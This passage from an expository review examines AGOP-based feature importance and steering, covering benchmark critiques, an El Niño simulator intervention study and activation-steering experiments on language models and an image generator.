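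The credit results provide very little evidence. The original network was 77.4% accurate, slightly worse than always predicting "no default", which would be right for about 78% of those customers. With such a weak model, a fall in accuracy after retraining may have little to do with losing useful features.

On Adult Income, removing the top 5% to 10% of columns raised accuracy to about 82% for every method except LIME. Katakam suggests that the retrained network switched to correlated columns. Another possibility is that the network overfits less with fewer columns. Katakam didn't include a random ranking, so we can't tell whether any of the five methods did better than chance. Several popular methods had failed to beat a random ranking in the original ROAR experiments.

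### Images with a planted shape

Katakam's image study tests the plain AGOP diagonal, under the name AGOP-Global, as one fixed map for every image. It compares this map with AGOP-Weighted and several standard saliency methods, but not with SHAP or permutation importance.

The first benchmark, XAI-TRIS, consists of grey images of 8 × 8 pixels. Each contains a four-pixel shape, a T or an L, that determines the class. A convolutional network with 234 parameters classified the images. The overlap score is the number of pixels in both the shape and the highlighted area, divided by the number in either.

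| Method | Linear | Multiplicative | Moving shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.061 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.201 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.218 | 0.048 | 0.540 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.181 | 0.165 | 0.242 |
| GradCAM | 0.113 | 0.014 | 0.098 |
| AGOP-Weighted | 0.314 | 0.204 | 0.233 |
| AGOP diagonal | 0.235 | 0.337 | 0.080 |

In the linear scenario, the shape has a fixed position and adds brightness to the background. AGOP-Weighted did best, probably because the average slopes show where shapes can appear and the local gradient adds information about each image.

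In the multiplicative scenario, where the shape multiplies the background values, the AGOP diagonal scored seven times as high as Integrated Gradients. According to Katakam, this is because the gradients in a single image depend on its random background, while averaging squared gradients over many images brings out the shape.

The choice of baseline may also have lowered the score of Integrated Gradients, which was below that of a random map. Katakam used a black image as the baseline, so if the multiplication darkens the shape's pixels, they end up close to the baseline and receive little attribution. Gradient saliency and SmoothGrad don't multiply by the pixel value, and both did better. Katakam left other baselines for future work.

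The results reverse when the shape appears at random positions and angles. Integrated Gradients follows the shape from image to image and scores 0.540, while the AGOP diagonal spreads over the whole image and falls to 0.080, close to the score of a random map. Even when the shapes don't move, no single map can have an average overlap above 0.5 if the T and the L occupy separate places and are equally common.

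Katakam also computed the "AGOP diagonal" in these experiments by adding up squared gradients during training, while the weights were still changing, and skipped images that the network misclassified at the time. The result therefore differs slightly from the diagonal for the trained network. The map kept improving after accuracy levelled off, which could mean that the network's features were still improving, or simply that the average contained more gradients.

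### The XOR scenario

In the fourth scenario, the class depends on an XOR of the shape's pixel values. Katakam concludes that all methods fail, because none has an overlap above 0.01. The AGOP diagonal scored −0.062 and Integrated Gradients −0.142. But an overlap computed as described can't be negative. Katakam notes that negative values mean the background received more attribution than the shape, so this table must use a different calculation, and its scores aren't comparable with the others.

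The diagonal does better on the other measures. Its brightest pixel was inside the shape for 50% of the images, compared with 5% for a random map, and it had the best deletion and insertion scores of any method. The diagonal therefore seems to contain useful information about the XOR task, as expected, since squared gradients can't cancel.

Deletion and insertion scores are also inconclusive. In the linear scenario, GradCAM had the best scores on both tests, although its brightest pixel was never inside the shape. The network's last feature map has only 3 × 3 cells, too few to locate a four-pixel shape. Either the network also responds to pixels outside the shape, or these tests are too crude to detect a badly placed map.

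### Computer-generated scenes

The second image benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, contains realistic computer-generated scenes with three to ten metal or rubber objects. The original task is to answer a question about one object. Katakam changed the task to identifying the most common material in the scene and kept 4,952 images in which at least 60% of the objects share a material. A ResNet-18, a standard image network, reached 91.5% accuracy. The correct area is all the objects, which cover about 16% of the pixels.

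| Method | Overlap | Brightest pixel on an object |
|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.130 | 16% |
| Gradient saliency | 0.124 | 28% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.109 | 29% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.179 | 11% |
| GradCAM | 0.129 | 0.2% |
| AGOP-Weighted | 0.129 | 20% |
| AGOP diagonal | 0.149 | 0% |

In Katakam's comparison, SmoothGrad had the highest overlap by a clear margin. The AGOP diagonal was only slightly better than a random map, and AGOP-Weighted was no better than random. Katakam reports that AGOP-Weighted beat Integrated Gradients by 18% and the diagonal beat it by 37%, and takes this to confirm the earlier findings, but Integrated Gradients had a lower overlap than the random map.

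The AGOP diagonal has the same brightest pixel for every image, and that pixel didn't fall on an object in any of the 500 test scenes. Deletion and insertion scores don't distinguish the methods. The insertion score was 0.503 for a random map and between 0.492 and 0.505 for all the others. The AGOP diagonal had the same deletion score as a random map.

The low scores don't prove that the explanations are unfaithful. Nobody knows whether the network relies on whole objects, and it might recognise metal from a few reflections. A faithful map would then cover only a small part of the correct area. For the same reason, SmoothGrad's higher overlap is weak evidence that its maps are more faithful.

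### The comparison that is still missing

No published study seems to have compared the plain AGOP diagonal with mean absolute SHAP values, permutation importance and tree-based scores on the same data. Katakam's two studies mainly test local methods derived from the AGOP. Duan and Ökten compared SHAP with a Shapley-style score that combines the diagonal and off-diagonal entries. The El Niño study did not include permutation importance or tree-based scores.

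Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable QSPR Modeling using Recursive Feature Machines and Multi-scale Fingerprints*, come closest. They trained RFMs to predict how well molecules dissolve, using features that mostly record which chemical fragments a molecule contains. They scored each molecule by xᵀMx, where x holds its standardised features. This is a single number, but it splits naturally into one term per feature, x_j(Mx)_j. Averaged over the data, feature j's term is

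Σ_k V_jk M_jk

where V is the covariance matrix of the features. This is feature j's part of the covariance-weighted sum from the previous section, and it equals the AGOP diagonal entry M_jj if the standardised features are uncorrelated.

Shen and colleagues compared the top ten features by AGOP score with the top ten by permutation importance and by SHAP, all for the same RFM. They used two datasets and three ways of describing molecules.

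| Dataset and number of features | Shared with permutation importance | Shared with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| ESOL, 167 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ESOL, 2,048 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| ESOL, 311 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| FreeSolv, 167 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| FreeSolv, 2,048 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| FreeSolv, 311 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Shen and colleagues describe this as a high correlation. All the overlaps are far above chance, since two random sets of ten out of 167 features would share fewer than one on average. But three out of ten is poor agreement for anyone who wants to know which fragments matter most. They don't report how well permutation importance and SHAP agreed with each other, so we can't tell which score differed most from the others on FreeSolv. Agreement between scores also doesn't show that any of the rankings is right.

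They also use the scores for individual molecules to infer whether a fragment makes a molecule more or less soluble. The scores can't show this, because the AGOP doesn't record the overall sign of the model's output.

Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods*, tested the mean squared derivative on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They compared it with Sobol indices, the Morris method and others by checking how well the highest-ranked pixels alone could identify the digit. With only 84 of the 784 pixels, the Morris method gave the highest accuracy, while the results for the mean squared derivative were inconsistent. This may not apply to the AGOP, because their formula integrates the squared derivative over all possible images, most of which look like random noise, whereas the AGOP averages it over real digits.

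The only comparison with a tree-based criterion uses the AGOP's leading eigenvector, not its diagonal. Beaglehole and colleagues used 19 large datasets to test different ways of choosing where xRFM splits the data. One version splits along the AGOP's leading eigenvector, and another on the single feature with the largest information gain, as a random forest would. With the same averaging across neighbouring groups, the typical error on the seven regression datasets was 0.344 for the AGOP and 0.341 for the tree criterion. On the 12 classification datasets, it was 0.116 for both. The two criteria were therefore about equally useful for dividing the data, but they could still rank the features differently.

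## Do AGOP directions change outcomes when inputs are changed?

Two importance scores can agree because they share a flaw. For example, gradient saliency and the AGOP both give the lender's rounded postcode index a score of zero, but changing the index by 0.1 and rerunning the model would reveal its effect. An intervention like this checks an explanation against the model's behaviour rather than another score.

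Changing a model's input tests whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Changing the system that the model describes tests whether the explanation also holds for that system, since the model may be wrong about it. Hui and colleagues could do both in their El Niño study because the system was a climate simulator.

### Dividing credit and finding a direction

Their example f = x_1 − x_2 at the input (1, −1) shows why a correct explanation can be a poor guide to changing the input. As described earlier, Integrated Gradients assigns +1 to each feature, but moving the input in the corresponding direction, (1, 1), leaves the output at 2. SHAP assigns the same values if both features have mean zero.

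Moving the input along (1, −1) instead, say to (1.5, −1.5), raises the output to 3. This is the direction of the AGOP's only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue. But the AGOP diagonal is (1, 1), which is as useless a direction as the credits. Only the off-diagonal entries show that the two features have to move in opposite directions.

In this case, dividing each credit by its feature's signed distance from the baseline gives the right direction, because 1/1 = 1 and 1/(−1) = −1 are the components of the gradient. This step is exact only for linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that credits can add up to a prediction without showing how the output responds to small changes in the inputs.

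### An explanation built from the whole matrix

El Niño is a warming of the eastern tropical Pacific that recurs every few years, and La Niña is the corresponding cooling. Hui and colleagues trained neural networks to forecast the average sea temperature anomaly in that region, usually ten months ahead. The data came from 12,000 simulated years of the Zebiak–Cane model, a simplified 1987 model of the tropical Pacific and its atmosphere.

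Each input has 2,162 features. Of these, 2,160 are the values of four fields on a 20 × 27 grid: sea surface temperature, two components of the ocean currents, and the depth of the thermocline, the boundary between warm upper water and cold deep water. The other two encode the season. The three networks were a fully connected network, a convolutional network (CNN) and a vision transformer, which processes the map in small patches. Each had a little over 200,000 parameters and explained more than 95% of the variance at ten months.

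The explanation for an input x is the direction

e(x) = M^(1/2)(x − μ) / ‖M^(1/2)(x − μ)‖

where μ is the average input and M^(1/2) has the same eigenvectors as M but the square roots of its eigenvalues. The formula splits the input's departure from average into its components along the eigenvectors, multiplies each component by the model's root-mean-square slope in that direction, and adds them up again. Patterns that the network ignores drop out. Unlike Katakam's methods, it doesn't use the gradient at x.

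This construction also gives the direction a sign, which an eigenvector lacks. If M has only one non-zero eigenvalue, e(x) is the corresponding eigenvector, pointing toward the input's side of the average. In the example above, the construction gives (1, −1) at the input (1, −1) and (−1, 1) at the input (−1, 1).

### The four scores

Hui and colleagues defined four scores for comparing explanations, each with a best value of 1:

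- **Sensitivity** is |∇f(x)ᵀe| / ‖∇f(x)‖. It compares how fast the output changes along e with how fast it changes along the gradient, the steepest direction.
- **Attribution** keeps only the part of the input's departure from average that lies along e, which is αe with α = eᵀ(x − μ). The score is R = [f(μ + αe) − f(μ)] / [f(x) − f(μ)], or 1/R if R is above 1 or below −1.
- **Robustness** is the average of e(x)ᵀe(z) over the 1% of training inputs z that are closest to x.
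- **Coherence** is eᵀAe / eᵀDe. The matrix A has a 1 for every pair of neighbouring grid points in the same field, and D counts each point's neighbours. A constant map scores 1 and a checkerboard scores −1.

The table gives the scores for the strongest El Niño in the test data (4.45°C), forecast ten months ahead. Each cell lists the scores for the fully connected network, the CNN and the transformer, in that order.

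| Score | AGOP direction | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.61 / 0.36 / 0.32 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.16 / 0.27 / 0.41 | 0.14 / 0.37 / 0.52 |
| Attribution | 0.90 / 0.83 / 0.95 | 0.87 / 0.20 / 0.037 | 0.14 / 0.035 / 0.67 | 0.16 / 0.0015 / 0.60 |
| Robustness | 0.88 / 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.64 / 0.41 / 0.46 | 0.48 / 0.44 / 0.56 | 0.58 / 0.55 / 0.64 |
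| Coherence | 0.67 / 0.80 / 0.34 | 0.59 / 0.51 / 0.13 | 0.38 / 0.39 / 0.13 | 0.38 / 0.48 / 0.13 |

The AGOP direction has the highest attribution, robustness and coherence for every network. Its lead is larger for longer forecasts. One month ahead, all four methods have a robustness of at least 0.94. Twelve months ahead, the AGOP direction still scores 0.80 for robustness and 0.72 for coherence, while the other methods score between 0.38 and 0.55 on both.

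The gradient has a sensitivity of 1 by definition. A sensitivity of 0.36 means that the CNN's output changes about a third as fast along the AGOP direction as along the gradient, but about 20 times as fast as along a typical random direction in 2,162 dimensions. However, the CNN was just as sensitive to the GradientSHAP direction, and the transformer was clearly more sensitive to it than to the AGOP direction.

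### How much the scores show

The way the scores are defined partly favours the AGOP direction. An "explanation" that ignored the network and returned x − μ, the input's difference from the average, would get an attribution score of exactly 1 for any model, because projecting x − μ onto itself loses nothing. That is higher than any score in the table. It would probably also do well on robustness, because that test uses the most similar inputs, and on coherence, because temperatures and currents vary smoothly across an ocean. The AGOP direction starts from x − μ and reweights it. Hui and colleagues didn't include x − μ as a baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of the AGOP's lead comes from the network's gradients.

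GradientSHAP's attribution score for the CNN is only 0.0015 because the score treats GradientSHAP's credits as a direction. This is the same misreading as in the x_1 − x_2 example, where the attribution score of (1, 1) is exactly 0. The credits still add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, apart from sampling error.

Some of the robustness comes from averaging, since every input shares the same matrix M. If the network's response changed sharply between similar inputs, a stable explanation would hide that. Physicists want explanations to be coherent, but an irregular explanation may be the faithful one. For example, the transformer's AGOP direction shows the edges of its patches, probably because the transformer processes the map patch by patch.

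Ten months before the El Niño, the CNN's AGOP direction has a deeper thermocline along the equator and a shallower one in the southeastern Pacific. The equatorial part fits the standard theory that warm water builds up there before an El Niño. Hui and colleagues suspect the southeastern part may be peculiar to the Zebiak–Cane model. The thermocline pattern for the strongest La Niña is almost exactly the reverse (cosine similarity −0.959). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because reversing the input's departure from average always reverses the explanation, whatever the network has learned.

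Ocean currents make up more than half of the squared entries in both directions, but their patterns only weakly resemble those that precede typical strong events, with cosine similarities of 0.33 and 0.36. So the network responds to current patterns that do not regularly precede strong events.

### Steering the climate simulator

To test whether the directions matter outside the network, Hui and colleagues intervened in the simulator. The simulator uses 28,591 variables on other grids, so they couldn't add e directly to its state. They made nine small changes over three months so that the final state reached a target value of eᵀx. An optimiser searched for changes that would do this while staying as close as possible to the simulator's normal variation. The simulator then ran freely for ten months.

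They first altered the two extreme events. Increasing eᵀx by up to 30% strengthened the events little or not at all, while reducing it weakened and eventually reversed them.

They then took ten ordinary starting states and raised eᵀx to its value before the extreme event. Nine of the ten El Niño runs ended between 4.33 and 4.59°C, close to the original event's 4.45°C, and the tenth reached 3.16°C. The La Niña runs fell short of the original −2.14°C, ending between −1.86 and −1.46°C. One of the ten La Niña optimisations failed, so they left it out.

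The comparison included the other three explanations and a composite, which is the average state before the strongest 10% of events and needs no neural network.

| Direction | El Niño runs completed | La Niña runs completed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP | 10 | 9 | Largest average warming; strong cooling |
| Gradient | 10 | 8 | Less warming; cooling similar to the AGOP's |
| Composite | 10 | 10 | Less warming; cooling similar to the AGOP's |
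| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 6 | Less consistent |
| GradientSHAP | 10 | 10 | Less consistent |

Every completed run with the AGOP, the gradient or the composite moved the temperature in the intended direction. For El Niño, the AGOP worked best of the five. For La Niña, averaging past events worked about as well, so explaining the network added little. The La Niña averages cover different sets of starting states because different runs failed.

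These results are stronger evidence than the scores, since the simulator could have failed to respond. But the optimiser changed more than the features in e. If the simulator and the network used the same variables and the optimiser made one change at the end, that change would be proportional to Ce, where C is the covariance matrix of the simulator's states. This is the same covariance weighting that gave a suppressor variable a score of zero. If currents had no effect on El Niño but usually accompanied a deep thermocline, a direction made up only of currents could still produce an El Niño, because the optimiser would also deepen the thermocline when it changed the currents.

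The AGOP direction also contains a filtered copy of the extreme event's own starting state, so raising eᵀx moves other states towards one known to produce the event. The composite has a similar advantage, but the AGOP direction still performed better for El Niño. These results come from one El Niño and one La Niña in a simplified climate model, and nobody has shown that the same directions would work in the real Pacific.

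A good steering direction also doesn't rank features by overall importance. For f = 5x_1² + ½x_2² with independent standard normal features, the AGOP diagonal is (100, 1). At the input (0, 2), the explanation e is (0, 1), which gives no weight to x_1 because x_1 is at its average there. That is reasonable for this input but doesn't show which feature matters more overall.

### Concepts inside language models

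Researchers have also used AGOP directions to change what language models write. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, look for a direction among these numbers that corresponds to a concept such as poetic style:

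1. Collect prompts and label each one 1 if it involves the concept and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Record the activations of each prompt's last token at every layer.
3. Train an RFM at each layer to predict the label from the activations.
4. Take the leading eigenvector of that RFM's AGOP, and choose its sign so that it points towards the concept.
5. While the language model writes, add a multiple of this vector to the activations at each layer.

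The AGOP here describes the RFM, not the language model. It shows which activations help the RFM recognise the concept. Only the last step tests whether changing those activations affects the text.

As few as 64 labelled prompts were enough for some concepts. RFMs sometimes recognised concepts only slightly better than simpler methods did. On a standard test for spotting made-up answers, combining RFMs from all layers of one model gave 93.8% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for logistic regression.

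Beaglehole and colleagues compared steering with the AGOP direction to steering with four others: the weights of a linear regression, the weights of a logistic regression, the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and the main direction of variation in the differences between paired prompts, found by principal component analysis (PCA). They asked two language models to rewrite Python programs and steered them towards JavaScript, and GPT-4o graded the results. The AGOP direction did best overall, and PCA produced no valid translations. When they steered towards Mandarin, German or Spanish, all five methods did about equally well.

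They also steered a model to take "Newton" to mean the American football player Cam Newton. With the AGOP direction, the model described his career. With PCA, it called him a basketball champion, and with linear regression, it credited Newton with inventing baseball. These few selected examples illustrate the difference between the methods but don't show how large it is overall.

The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the one that steers a model towards it, so it is surprising that detection directions work for steering at all. Suppose the activations for an English sentence are (s, 0), where s varies widely between sentences, and those for its Chinese translation are (s + 3, 1). The second number alone separates the languages perfectly, so an accurate classifier would find the direction (0, 1). But adding (0, 1) to an English sentence gives (s, 1), which is the Chinese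 translation of a different sentence. Adding the difference between the two languages' average activations, (3, 1), would give the correct translation. Beaglehole and colleagues illustrate the same possibility with a diagram, and call the link between detection and steering a fundamental open question.

A later version of this work, published in *Science* in February 2026, covers 512 concepts in five classes, including fears, moods and places. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding and applying a direction took less than a minute on one graphics processor and required fewer than 500 training examples. The researchers couldn't test the method on closed models such as Claude.

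### Is the AGOP direction special?

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, compared the same five methods on all 512 concepts, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged whether the steered answers to five questions expressed the concept.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
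| AGOP (from an RFM) | 78.2% |
| Difference in averages | 74.4% |
| PCA | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 69.7% |
| Linear regression | 50.8% |

The AGOP did slightly better than subtracting two averages, except for fears, where it did slightly worse. The choice of token mattered more than the method. Davarmanesh and colleagues got these figures by choosing, at each layer, the token with the most attention to the words introducing the concept. When they used one fixed token instead, the AGOP's success rate ranged from 26.6% to 61.3%, depending on the token. They also counted the best answer from several steering strengths for each question, so all the percentages are somewhat optimistic.

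The gap was much larger in an image generator. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) steered one towards the kuvasz, a breed of dog. The AGOP-based direction achieved 30.5% accuracy, compared with 6.2% for the difference in averages. The kuvasz is one of the thousand classes in ImageNet, so this result may not be typical.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, found no such advantage for the AGOP at a fixed steering strength. Their result is informative because three of the four researchers helped to develop RFMs. They steered four language models on 11 tasks, such as step-by-step arithmetic and translation, and also tried an adaptive strength, which a small learned formula computes from the activations at each token. The table averages their results over the four models. The last column shows how accurately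 a direction detects a concept, averaged over all layers. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Direction | Steering, fixed strength | Steering, adaptive strength | Detecting concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP (from an RFM) | 66% | 79% | 95% |
| Logistic regression | 68% | 76% | not reported |
| Difference in averages | 67% | 76% | not reported |
| Random direction | 29% | 62% | 67% |
| Single activation | 25% | 61% | 67% |

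At a fixed strength, all three learned directions far outperformed a random one, so they capture something that affects the output. But with an adaptive strength, a random direction steered almost as well as the learned directions had at a fixed strength. The strength formula learns from examples of the desired output and can apparently make up for a poor direction. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a direction represents the concept.

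The directions differ more in how well they detect concepts than in how well they steer. Hsu and colleagues also fine-tuned the models with two standard methods that learn their own directions. They steered well, with about 75% success on ten of the tasks, but their directions detected concepts only 70% to 72% of the time, barely better than random directions. The AGOP direction did well on both tests, but the RFM had trained on labelled examples of each concept, which the fine-tuning methods did not have.
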